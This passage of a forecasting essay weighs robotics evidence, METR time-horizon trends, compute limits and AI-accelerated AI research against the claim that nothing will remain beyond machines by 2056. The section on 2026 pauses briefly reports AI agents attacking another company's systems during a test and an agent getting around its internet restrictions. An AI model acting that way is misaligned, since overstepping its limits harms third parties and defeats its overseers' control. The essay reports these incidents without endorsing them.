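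Moravec attributed this gap to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built these skills into large parts of the brain, so we use them without noticing. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Moravec suspected that it isn't intrinsically difficult and only seems so because we are still bad at it. Another explanation is that engineers have had much better data for teaching machines to reason than to move. People have written down billions of arguments and calculations, but almost nobody has recorded the forces in their fingers while tying a shoelace. If this is the main reason, the gap should narrow as engineers collect such recordings.

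AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a broad sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for machines. Researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving these out makes the remaining tasks seem to fit the paradox whether or not it is true in general. The essay also points out that computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox, but around 2012 neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising objects, using ideas that mostly dated from before Moravec's book.

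So the paradox is a poor guide to what will be hard for machines in 2050, but it still describes a real contrast in 2026. Machines have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they still have trouble with doors. Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026) asked two leading roboticists whether their companies' best humanoids could handle any stairs or doorway. "Not reliably," answered Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics. Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, didn't think the problem was totally solved either.

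Robots have also become very good at some physical feats that most people find hard, such as running fast, but are still bad at chores that most people find easy. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, concludes that autonomous robots do well where their surroundings are controlled or small errors do little harm. These conditions explain robots' mixed results better than a division between mental and physical tasks does.

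Videos of robots are weak evidence of what they can do. A company can film twenty attempts and show one, arrange the room to suit the robot, or have someone steer it from out of shot. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Robots are really advancing because they’re learning to think for themselves* that even industry executives call clips of backflips and parkour misleading. Independent tests are rare, so we need to know who ran each trial and how much help the robot had.

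### Running races

Public races are better evidence of what robots can do than videos, because they are harder to fake. Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots in 2025. Only six of the 21 entrants finished, and the fastest took 2 hours 40 minutes. Operators had to guide most of the robots all the way, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026).

In April 2026 an autonomous robot built by the phone company Honor finished the Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The human record for the distance, set by Jacob Kiplimo a month earlier, is 57 minutes 20 seconds. About 40% of the robots in the race were autonomous, and people steered the rest by remote control. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) reports that a remote-controlled Honor robot was faster, at 48 minutes 19 seconds,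 but lost under scoring rules that favoured autonomy.

The winning robot crashed near the finish and somebody had to pick it up, which the rules allowed, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026). Alone, it would have had to get up by itself, though it had almost seven minutes to spare.

In August a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. It also won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, nearly five seconds faster than the human record. *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026) reports these times. It appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, but the races were held in public. Although a robot can't win an Olympic medal, running on a prepared course is no longer clearly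 beyond machines, but the races don't show that a robot could keep up with a good fell runner on wet rock.

### Table tennis and football

Ball games are harder than races because an opponent is trying to make the machine miss. Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, is an arm with eight joints that learned to play largely by trial and error. In April 2025 it played seven matches under the sport's official rules, with licensed umpires. It won three of five against elite players, who had more than ten years' experience and had played in regional or national championships. It lost both matches against professionals. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that Ace won seven of 13 games against the elite players but only one of seven against the professionals.

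Sony then improved the robot, and in December 2025 it beat three of four new opponents, losing only to one of the two professionals among them. The company reports another win against professionals in March 2026, according to Onmanorama's *Robot 'Ace' outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). A study in *Nature* covers the first seven matches, but the later results come only from Sony.

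Ace's nine cameras around the court can measure the ball's spin by following its logo, which no human player can do. To make the contest fair in other respects, Sony's designers kept the robot's speed and reach comparable to those of an athlete who trains at least 20 hours a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026). Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, said it would be easy to build a machine that sucked in the ball and fired it back too fast for anyone to return. That machine would win without playing table tennis in any interesting sense, whereas Ace plays the game well enough to beat competent players.

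Other table tennis robots have faced easier tests. At the Robot Games, a humanoid rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning in a showcase rather than a match. It had no cameras of its own, so it relied on ten mounted around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

Football is still far harder for robots. A player has to run, tackle, fall, get up and control a ball among 21 other people, using only his own senses. The organisers of RoboCup, a robot football tournament that began in 1997, aim to have a team of humanoids beat the human World Cup winners by 2050. Robots would only need to match a decent amateur side for football to stop being clearly beyond machines, but they can't do that either.

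### Chores in unfamiliar homes

A home is difficult for robots because nobody has arranged it for them and it changes every day. Rivière and Denain examined six chores using the best evidence available in February 2026, most of it from the companies that made the robots.

| Chore | What robots had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Succeeded on 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans | Commercial use on the full mix of household clothes |
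| Tidying a bedroom | Put things away and made beds in homes they had not trained in | Reliable success at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Loaded a dishwasher, wiped surfaces and scrubbed a greasy pan, on different robots | One robot that did the whole job |
| Taking out rubbish | Carried a bag out of a building, using the lift | Taking the bag out of its bin and closing it |
| Watering plants | Picked up a can, walked to the plants and poured | Keeping water off the leaves and the floor |
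| Cooking simple meals | Grilled meat, made an omelette and a sandwich | A salad or pasta dish made from start to finish |

The best evidence from paying customers comes from laundry. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the required standard. But towels are flat, rectangular and much alike. Other robots have folded clothes from an ordinary basket, at a tenth to a fifth of human speed. Their slowness may not matter much at home, where the owner can go out while the robot works.

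Remote control is a more serious problem when judging household robots. The company 1X planned to deliver its humanoid NEO to American homes during 2026, according to The Robot Report (2026). New Market Pitch's *Humanoid robots at home* explains that for chores NEO hasn't learned, the owner can schedule a session in which a person supervises it remotely. Remote supervision could make NEO a useful product, but a chore that needs it doesn't count as one the robot can do unaided.

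### Assembly, repairs and craft

Machines have long made identical things. The Jacquard loom was weaving patterned silk in 1804, and factory robots weld the same joint on thousands of cars. Working with pieces that vary is harder for them. Rivière and Denain looked for a robot that could build an unfamiliar piece of IKEA furniture and found none that could come close. In the best demonstration, a robot at Berkeley held planks of a single type in position while a person put in all the screws.

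Robots are better at plugging in connectors. One system inserted four types without a failure, though each insertion took 27 seconds. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed. These ports are all easy to reach. As of February, no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, where space is tight and it is hard to see.

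Rewiring or replumbing an old house is harder still. An electrician has to climb the stairs, lift a floorboard without splitting it, work out what somebody did decades ago and pull a new cable through a gap she can't see into. Some robots already lay bricks or survey building sites, but they do only single steps of the work. Nobody has run a proper trial of a robot rewiring an occupied house, and there is little point in running one while humanoid robots still have trouble with doors.

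Much craft work is difficult for the same reason. A machine can carve a chair leg from a digital design, but someone restoring a broken chair has to fit new wood to whatever is left of the old. Rivière and Denain mention a Chinese company's embroidery robot, but they advise scepticism because the only evidence is promotional video.

### Surgery and care

In surgery, a robot can be better than experts at one step without being able to do the whole job. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), developed by Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues, stitches soft tissue such as intestine. Krieger said it misplaced the needle less often than expert surgeons and spaced its stitches more evenly, according to Fortune (2024). In 2022 the team reported that STAR had rejoined cut intestines in live pigs.

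In 2025 Krieger's team had a different robot carry out a longer part of an operation. The robot, trained on recordings of surgery, worked on eight gallbladders taken from dead pigs. Removing a gallbladder involves clipping and cutting a duct and an artery. The team divided this work into 17 steps, and the robot completed them all on every organ, though more slowly than a surgeon. Dead tissue doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing. A surgeon also has to open the patient, deal with an artery that isn't where it should be, and sometimes decide to stop. Stitching is contested, but a whole operation on a living person is still clearly beyond machines.

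Looking after a baby or a frail adult also requires handling a body that is often wriggling or in pain. In 2025, Waseda University in Tokyo demonstrated a 150-kilogram humanoid robot called AIREC rolling a man onto his side, as a carer does to change a nappy or prevent bedsores. The man was a cooperative volunteer, and the developers hoped to have a usable version around 2030. Other robots carry supplies around hospitals or take passengers through airports in wheelchairs, but these jobs don't involve lifting or washing anyone.

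Researchers could safely test much of a robot's ability to care for a baby by using a doll full of sensors instead of a real baby. The doll could slip, choke on its milk and cry for different reasons. Experienced parents would pass most of such a test. No robot has shown that it could, and the robots now sold for homes are too clumsy to be expected to.

### Why handling things is hard

Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) names training data, cost, complexity, energy use and safety among the obstacles to wider use of humanoids. Cost matters least to whether an activity is beyond machines, because one very expensive robot that could do the work would show that it isn't.

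Touch is a large part of the problem. A human hand has roughly 17,000 nerve endings that respond to pressure, stretching and vibration, while many robots rely mainly on cameras, which can't see what the fingers cover. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of chores such as using a key, washing a greasy pan and turning socks inside out. Physical Intelligence, an American company that trains models to control robots, attempted them with an average success rate of about 52%, according to Rivière and Denain. Its robot could open a door with a key, but it turned the key the right way without looking at the lock, which suggests that it had learned which way that particular lock turned.

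Training data for robots is also scarce. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Generalist AI, which has one of the largest collections of robot data, had recorded about 270,000 hours, or 31 years, by late 2025. The difference is enormous, though an hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of handling objects.

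The robot also has to succeed thousands of times. A household robot that handles 200 objects a day with a 99% success rate would drop or misplace two of them every day. At 99.9%, it would do so about once every five days, which may be acceptable for a sock but is less so for a full saucepan. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots exceed 99% and may reach 99.9%, but those robots pick and move things in buildings designed around them and can call for a person when they get stuck.

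Batteries limit how long untethered robots can run. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours. Wheeled robots can last 10 to 20 hours, but they have trouble with slopes and rough ground. This is a minor difficulty for a fair trial, since a robot could change its battery between rooms.

A heavy robot can also hurt people. A robot twice as tall as another, with the same proportions, weighs about eight times as much, so it is far more dangerous if it falls. Béchard's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* reports that Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. That distance would rule out tasks such as bathing an elderly man.

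### Teaching robots with video, simulation and practice

Most of the leading companies now use a single large model to control a robot, instead of writing a separate program for each task. A common method has three stages:

1. Engineers start with a model that has already learned from pictures and text, so that it can recognise a mug and has some idea where mugs belong.
2. People steer robots by remote control through many tasks. From these recordings the model learns which movements to make, given what the cameras show and an instruction such as "put the mug away".
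3. Engineers train the model further on the particular task they want the robot to do well.

Other companies try to work around the shortage of recordings. 1X uses a model trained on video to generate what should happen next, then works out the movements that would produce it. Skild AI trains its model in simulation on many different robot bodies, and robots running it can adapt when a motor jams or a limb comes off. Simulation works well for walking and flying, where an error of a few centimetres rarely matters. It is less reliable for grasping, because it is hard to simulate exactly how a sponge squashes or a wet glass slips.

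Training on many tasks seems to help with each one. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with models trained for single tasks, in 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The broad model did at least as well on nearly all of the tasks. This makes it more likely that many physical skills will improve together.

The best measurements of how robots cope with new homes come from Physical Intelligence. It trained one model on data from about 104 homes, then tested it on tidying and cleaning in homes it had never seen. The model did almost as well as one trained on the test homes. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home. These results are encouraging, but the company ran the tests itself, and they covered only part of the difficulty. A new kitchen with clean worktops may be easier than a familiar one with dried porridge in the pan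 and a nearly full dishwasher, and Rivière and Denain found no tests of variations like these.

### Forecasts for robots

People who work on robots disagree about how much is left to do. The World Economic Forum's *The hardest advances in robotics are behind us* (2026) reports that industry leaders at the 2026 Davos meeting agreed that most of the basic technical work was complete, though experts there thought home robots needed further advances. Some of the speakers sell robots. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, people still have an advantage over robots in unpredictable surroundings.

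Published forecasts mostly concern sales and prices. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, 112 forecasters). A robot could meet that description and still be worse at ironing than a teenager. Bank of America expects three billion humanoids by 2060 and household robots in the 2040s, according to Fortune (2026). The 2040s fall within the claim's thirty years, but this is an investment bank's market projection, and it depends on abilities that nobody has demonstrated.

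The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and successful forecasters, has devoted one survey round to robotics. Its better-known forecast, a median date of 2050 for AGI, covers only non-physical work (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Even if that date is right, it doesn't predict when machines will be able to do physical work such as fixing a leaking pipe.

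Sceptics point to the slow spread of earlier inventions. Brooks writes that technologies such as electrification and container shipping reshaped the economy only after more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use. Production of humanoid robots rose tenfold in 2025, but their real-world use grew by only 10%, according to Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026). Both are good reasons to doubt that robots will soon do most physical work, but weaker reasons to doubt that some robot will be able to do it by 2056.

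Progress could speed up if machines did much of the research, and they already do a little of it. In 2023 Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write the scoring rules that simulated robots learn from. Its rules beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, and helped a simulated hand learn to spin a pen. The following year a related system trained a real robot dog to balance on a yoga ball. Systems that can now prove research-level theorems might design better simulators, sensors and training methods, and thousands of copies could work on them at once.

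The main objection is that robotics needs experiments in the physical world. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times in an afternoon, but testing whether a gripper lasts a month takes about a month. Better simulation would reduce the number of experiments needed, and laboratories can run many robots side by side once they have built them. Denain and Rivière (2026) make the related point in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* that robots, unlike software, have to be manufactured even after a leap in ability. That would delay the replacement of human workers by years. It would cause a much shorter delay in showing that robots can do the work, since a few hundred capable robots would be enough for fair trials. Thirty years also leaves time for many slow experiments.

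### Physical activities still clearly beyond machines

In 2026, competent people can do each of the following, and no machine can do any of them. The evidence is strongest for housework and assembly, where researchers have tested many robots on a specific task. For wiring, care and football, the evidence is mainly that robots fail at easier tasks.

| Activity | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Cooking ordinary meals in an unfamiliar kitchen | No robot had made a salad or pasta dish from start to finish by February 2026 |
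| Cleaning a whole kitchen after a meal | Robots had done the separate parts, but none had done them all |
| Assembling unfamiliar furniture | The best robot positioned one type of plank while a person did the screwing |
| Wiring or plumbing an existing house | Robots had not attempted the cabling inside a computer, and humanoids don't reliably manage stairs and doors |
| Restoring or mending damaged objects by hand | Robots that handle small parts have shown little ability to cope with unfamiliar ones |
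| Performing a whole operation on a living patient | Robots have completed parts of operations, on animals or removed organs |
| Caring for a baby or a frail adult | The best demonstrations involve single movements with a cooperative volunteer |
| Playing football against competent amateurs | No humanoid team can compete at that level |

Machines can almost fold laundry, and they may be able to tidy bedrooms next. Most of the other tasks in this group also require handling unfamiliar things reliably, which machines can't yet do. If they gain that ability, they might be able to do several of these tasks within a few years. Surgery and care would probably take longer, because robots can't learn to handle people by making hundreds of mistakes, as they can with saucepans.

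## Extrapolating measured trends to the 2050s

The trials of office work and robots measured what machines could do at particular dates. To project from those results to 2056, we have to extend a trend, and the best known is in the length of the tasks machines can complete. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced this measure, called the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

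### How METR measures time horizons

A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time. "Length" means the working time a skilled person needs. The machine itself usually finishes several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to do tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
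2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

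Each task has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could finish them in an hour. Debugging a complicated program is a better example, since each repair may reveal a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
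| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from a table that METR (2026) published in January, and a correction in March lowered the recent ones by up to 20%. The choice of tasks affects the values even more. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, then at 3 hours 34 minutes after enlarging its set of tasks.

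These errors are small compared with the overall rise. The horizon doubled at least eight times in the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, or about once every four and a half months. The original study found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, and in METR's January figures the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the value for Mythos Preview is only a lower limit. It tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider the figures robust, and its public record had no later value as of early September.

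### From 16 hours to a working lifetime

Someone who works 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years works 80,000 hours. That is 5,000 times the 16-hour horizon, so the horizon would have to double about 12.3 more times to reach it (2^12.3 ≈ 5,000).

| Time per doubling | Time for 12.3 doublings | Date reached, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.1 years | 2030 |
| 7 months | 7.2 years | 2033 |
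| 2 years | 24.6 years | About the end of 2050 |

The pace could also change. If the horizon doubled every four months until the end of 2027 and every two years after that, it would reach a working lifetime in about 2042.

These dates are for a 50% success rate, which is too low for most work. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Under this model, an agent's 99% horizon is one sixty-ninth of its 50% horizon, so a machine with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

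Making up that difference takes another 6.1 doublings. These add only two years if each takes four months, but twelve if each takes two years, which would move the date from 2050 to about 2063, outside the thirty-year window. Reliability therefore matters much more if progress is slow, though demanding 99% success at a forty-year task would be unreasonable, since people often fail at those too.

### What time horizons leave out

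Even if a machine reached a horizon of 80,000 hours, some human activities could remain clearly beyond machines. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and none involves comforting a patient or mending a chair.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a machine can do half of each kind of task, even within the field where the horizon was measured. The claim that no human activity will still be clearly beyond machines depends on whether they learn to do the kinds of tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

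The tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work, because they come with full instructions and a program can usually mark the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also timed people who were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need much less time.

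Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the horizon is about 20 times longer on programming tasks whose results are easy to check and two or three times shorter on a random selection of AI companies' internal tasks. So horizons within software alone differ by a factor of about 40 to 60, or five to six doublings.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other fields. Time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they were growing at a similar rate. Progress in driving was slower, with data on Tesla's driver-assistance system implying a doubling about every 20 months. Driving is the closest of these fields to physical work, so 20 months may be a better guess for robots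 than four, though even that comes from a single activity for which companies have recorded millions of hours of people driving.

### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks to avoid relying on one kind of task. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model, so models can be compared on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

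If that continued, the best score in 2056 would be about 580. Nobody can say what a machine with that score could do, because the points don't correspond to any human ability. An index is more useful for telling whether progress is speeding up, though the answer depends on which benchmarks it includes. Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that AECI includes more programming and agent tasks, and that advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's index.

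### Power, chips, money and data

Much of the past improvement came from using more computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the computation used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, may add another factor of three. Together these are equivalent to multiplying computing power more than thirtyfold a year.

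In a 2024 study of whether the growth in computation could last until 2030, Epoch AI concluded that a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be feasible by then. Electricity and the supply of advanced chips would be the tightest limits. A single site might need up to five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

Money is likely to become the tightest limit after 2030. Suppose the largest training run now costs $1 billion, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year as chips improve. To keep computation growing 4.5-fold a year, spending must grow about 3.2-fold a year. After ten years, one run would cost about $113 trillion, close to the world's annual output. A different starting cost would change when spending reaches that level by only a few years, so the present growth rate can't last beyond the 2030s.

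If spending then stopped growing and chips kept improving at the same rate, computation would rise about 840-fold over the following twenty years. At today's pace, the same increase takes four and a half years. The slow row of the table, with a doubling every two years, is therefore a reasonable projection for the 2040s if nothing replaces growth in spending. It could be too optimistic, because chips may improve more slowly as their parts approach the size of atoms.

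Training text is also running short. Epoch AI has estimated that developers will have used about all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can train models on problems instead, but this works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics.

Ord expects an appreciable slowdown sooner, from 2027. He argues that recent progress depended on two ways of using more computation, both of which soon become expensive. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. When this is 1% of the cost of training a model, companies can do ten times as much of it and pay only 9% more. Once it is half the cost, doing ten times as much makes the total 5.5 times as large. The other is letting a model reason for longer before it answers, which the company pays for every time somebody uses the model. Ord estimated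 from OpenAI's published charts that reinforcement learning would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the improvement from a hundredfold increase in reasoning.

His argument is sound as far as computing power goes. But developers could avoid the slowdown if they found better methods fast enough, and by late 2026 there was evidence that AI was helping them do so.

### Pauses in 2026

Companies can also slow down on purpose. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents had attacked another company's systems during a test. It paused again in September when an agent got around its internet restrictions. It still released GPT-6.2 Astra later in the year.

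On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making sure the model does what its developers intend). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new leading model to help build a more capable one. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date. It concedes that the company had already mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

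Six weeks is less than half a percent of thirty years. A compulsory 90-day wait could have a larger effect, because a developer could then use a new model to help build the next at most about four times a year. Only a halt lasting decades, in every country with enough chips, would decide whether some activity is still clearly beyond machines in 2056. That looks unlikely at present. Several leading developers supported Amodei's earlier call to slow down, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

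### AI doing AI research

If machines take over AI research, they could make up for slower growth in computing power. AI companies publish their own measures of this shift. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. That month OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

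The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company examining internal data and interviewing researchers. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of this acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress.

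The estimate is less certain than the headlines suggested. It rests largely on AECI scores, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

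Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but argued that publishing the details would help others go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His reason is plausible, but the removal leaves everyone else relying on METR's judgment.

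Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling researchers' speed. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from more computation and from better methods. If computation grows no faster than before, methods have to supply all the extra progress, so they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The growth rates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imply about 2.7.
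2. Researchers need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of new methods depends on the square root of labour, so labour must increase by the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and a faster pace uses them up sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers now need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

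Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, which is close to her guess. But that number came from informal polls and interviews, and people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

Cotra's third step is also a reason that a faster pace of progress may not sustain itself. As ideas get harder to find, AI has to contribute more and more to keep progress at its new rate. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes this as a loop in which better AI does more research, and more research produces better AI. The loop accelerates without extra computing power only if each improvement brings the next one sooner.

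If the first doubling of some ability takes a year and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If each later doubling takes 25% longer instead, ten take about 33 years. The first year looks the same in both cases, so we can't tell from one year of faster progress at one company which case we are in. Davidson thinks the METR report is strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

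Anthropic's formal threshold for AI-driven acceleration is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (Zinner 2026, in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold.

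### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes AI forecasts, revised its forecast dates a few days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their forecast for the superhuman researcher assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they want one.

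| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

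The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. They rely heavily on METR's report, Anthropic's figures and what Anthropic's staff say about themselves, so one error there could shift several dates. Lifland and colleagues also wrote quickly and warned that their modelling might contain mistakes.

Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they now infer. The previous update from the AI Futures Project had changed its dates only slightly. A forecast that moves this far on one report could move back on the next, so relying on 2027 in particular would be unwise. But even if they are ten years too early, the AI researcher they predict will arrive with nearly twenty years of the window left, enough time for many of the slow physical experiments that robotics needs.

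### Why thirty years is more forgiving than five

To reach a working lifetime in five years, METR's time horizon would have to double about every 4.9 months. A five-year forecast would therefore fail if the doubling time rose from four months to six. Over thirty years, the horizon would need to double only every 29 months on average, about seven times slower than every four months. A two-year pause would make many five-year forecasts wrong, but it would move even the slow date in the table only from 2050 to 2052.

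But a trend can also stop. The original horizon data began in 2019, so extending them to 2056 means projecting about four times as many years as METR has measured. METR has seen no sign of the growth levelling off, but it notes that growth that later levels off looks exponential at first. Airliners, for example, roughly tripled their cruising speed between the DC-3 of the 1930s and the Boeing 707 of 1958. Apart from Concorde and its Soviet rival, they have hardly got faster since, because supersonic flight was too expensive and too noisy.

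Investment therefore has to continue until machines reach the required ability or better methods make the money less important. Investors could lose patience if AI earned less than its data centres cost. Progress might then resemble the slow row of the table for decades, though there would still be time for a recovery. Continued progress also depends on governments not imposing a lasting halt. They are more likely to try after a disaster than in an ordinary year, so the short pauses of 2026 are weak evidence of how they would respond to one.

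The hardest assumption to check is that the methods will work for activities nobody has measured. More time doesn't help if a trend in software has little to do with physical work such as bathing a frail man. If a household robot could now work in a strange kitchen for one minute with a 50% chance of success, that time horizon would have to double about nine times to reach an eight-hour day at the same success rate. At the 20 months per doubling that METR found for driving, this would take about 15 years. The robot would reach that point in the early 2040s, with time left to become more reliable by the 2050s, but nobody has yet measured a horizon for kitchen work or shown that it doubles.

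## What surveys of experts predict and how their earlier forecasts fared

There are no measured trends for most physical work, so any date for when machines will be able to do every human activity is partly a guess. Several thousand AI researchers have given dates in surveys since 2016, and enough time has passed to check some of the earlier ones.

### The AI Impacts surveys

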